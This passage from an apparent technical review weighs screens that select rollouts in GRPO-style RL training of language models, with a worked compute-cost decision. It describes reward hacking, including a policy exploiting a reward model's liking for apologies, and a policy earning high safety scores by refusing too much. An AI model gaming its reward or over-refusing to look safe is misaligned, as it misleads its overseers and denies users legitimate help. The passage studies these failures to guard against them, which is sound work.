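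Some evidence also suggests that selection can be harmless. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used a model to choose among an agent's possible actions. A judge found reward hacking in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, with no significant increase from selection. However, the paper did not train a model on the chosen actions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that training can make an error common even if it was rare in the original model.

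Checkable answers reduce these problems but don't remove them. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026), the policy rewrote the last tenth of the reasoning in its correct solutions. For short solutions to hard problems, as few as 74% of the new versions were correct. The rare successes that most screens favour may therefore be partly due to luck.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested in isolation whether selecting high-advantage responses speeds up reward hacking. One could test this by training copies of the same policy with the same reward model on the selected responses, a random subset and all responses, then comparing their gold-model quality at equal drift.

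In the meantime, a developer can read a sample of the responses that the screen keeps. While developing R2M, Huang and colleagues found that a reward model had learned to favour apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. A pattern like that should be easy to spot in the sample. It also helps to shorten the time that the policy spends optimising a reward it can exploit, which is why the open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) runs its learned-reward stage last. Because a screen fits more updates into each hour, drift and held-out quality are better guides than time for deciding when to stop training. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback also slows the decline, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with each round.

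### Rare safety-relevant examples

No published test appears to cover this risk either. Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 1% of the time. With eight rollouts, 92% of groups contain no harmful answer, so the prompt usually looks solved. Skipping it for one update does little harm, but if a rule permanently removed solved prompts, the failure would go undetected. When a harmful answer does appear, PODS would probably keep it because of its low score, while the zero-price Kondo gate would drop it.

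The safest approach is to label safety-related prompts and exempt them from the screen until a test justifies including them. The trainer should also record the fraction kept for each category of prompt. Evaluation needs many prompts, because even 3,000 with no harmful answers show only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. It should also cover harmless requests, because a policy can earn a high safety score by refusing too much.

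### A worked decision

A hypothetical GRPO run trains an 8-billion-parameter chat model, with a learned reward model and a drift penalty in the loss. Prompts average 200 tokens and responses 600, with 16 responses per prompt and one update per batch. Of every 100 seconds, generation takes 50, reward scoring 6, the reference model 6, the update 36 and weight transfer 2. Of the update's 36 seconds, the forward pass takes 11, the backward pass 22, and the optimiser and gradient exchange together take 3.

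| Option | Time saved | Speed-up | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop uniform groups | About 0 s | 1.00 | Nearly unchanged |
| Keep 8 of 16 by maximum variance | 19.5 s | 1.24 | Changed |
| Keep a random 8 of 16 | 19.5 s | 1.24 | Unchanged, apart from small-group effects |
| Generate only 8 | 22.5–47.5 s | 1.29–1.90 | Nearly unchanged, but noisier |
| Random prefixes, PS-PPO | 16 s | 1.19 | Unchanged |
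| Kondo gate, 3% of tokens | About 20 s | 1.25 | Changed |

These figures assume balanced GPUs and a screen that runs before the reference model. The range for generating eight responses depends on how much the slowest response determines generation time. The PS-PPO row uses the 45% cut in update time that Hwang and Kim measured with responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

Dropping groups whose responses all score the same saves almost nothing, because graded scores rarely tie. The Kondo gate can skip only the responses that scored below average, roughly half the group, because the tokens it keeps are scattered through the others. It would also train only on responses the reward model scored above average, which is the riskiest choice with a learned reward. PS-PPO is unbiased, but it performed worse than DAPO in Hwang and Kim's tests with reward models.

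That leaves maximum variance as the screen to test, with the smaller group as its main rival. It should pass these tests before adoption:

1. The gradient matches the ordinary trainer's when the screen keeps everything.
2. A typical step takes no more than about 83 seconds, which allows a little overhead.
3. At equal GPU-hours, with each method's learning rate tuned, the screen beats the full update, the random half and the group of eight over five paired seeds.
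4. A second evaluator, used for neither training nor selection, finds quality within three points of the full update's at equal drift.
5. Harmful answers and unnecessary refusals are no more common than in the unscreened run.

If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, five paired seeds give an interval of about ±2.5 points. This is close to the three-point margin, so noisier runs would need more seeds. The screen also stops saving compute if training with it takes 24% more steps to reach the same quality.

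Testing also takes compute. Trying three learning rates for each of the four methods takes 12 pilot runs, and then running five seeds of each method takes another 20. If each pilot is a tenth as long as a full run, the 32 pilots use as much compute as 3.2 full runs. At a saving of 19.5% per run, the developer would need about 17 full runs to recover that. A developer planning only a few runs would do better to speed up generation. Cutting generation time by 24%, as Kim and colleagues did, would save 12 seconds per step without dropping anything from the update.

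The answer changes when updates take longer. In Singh and colleagues' runs, with responses of at most 380 tokens, plain GRPO spent 61% of its time on updates. Halving that would make a run 1.44 times faster, and the savings from 11 full runs would make up for the same pilot runs.
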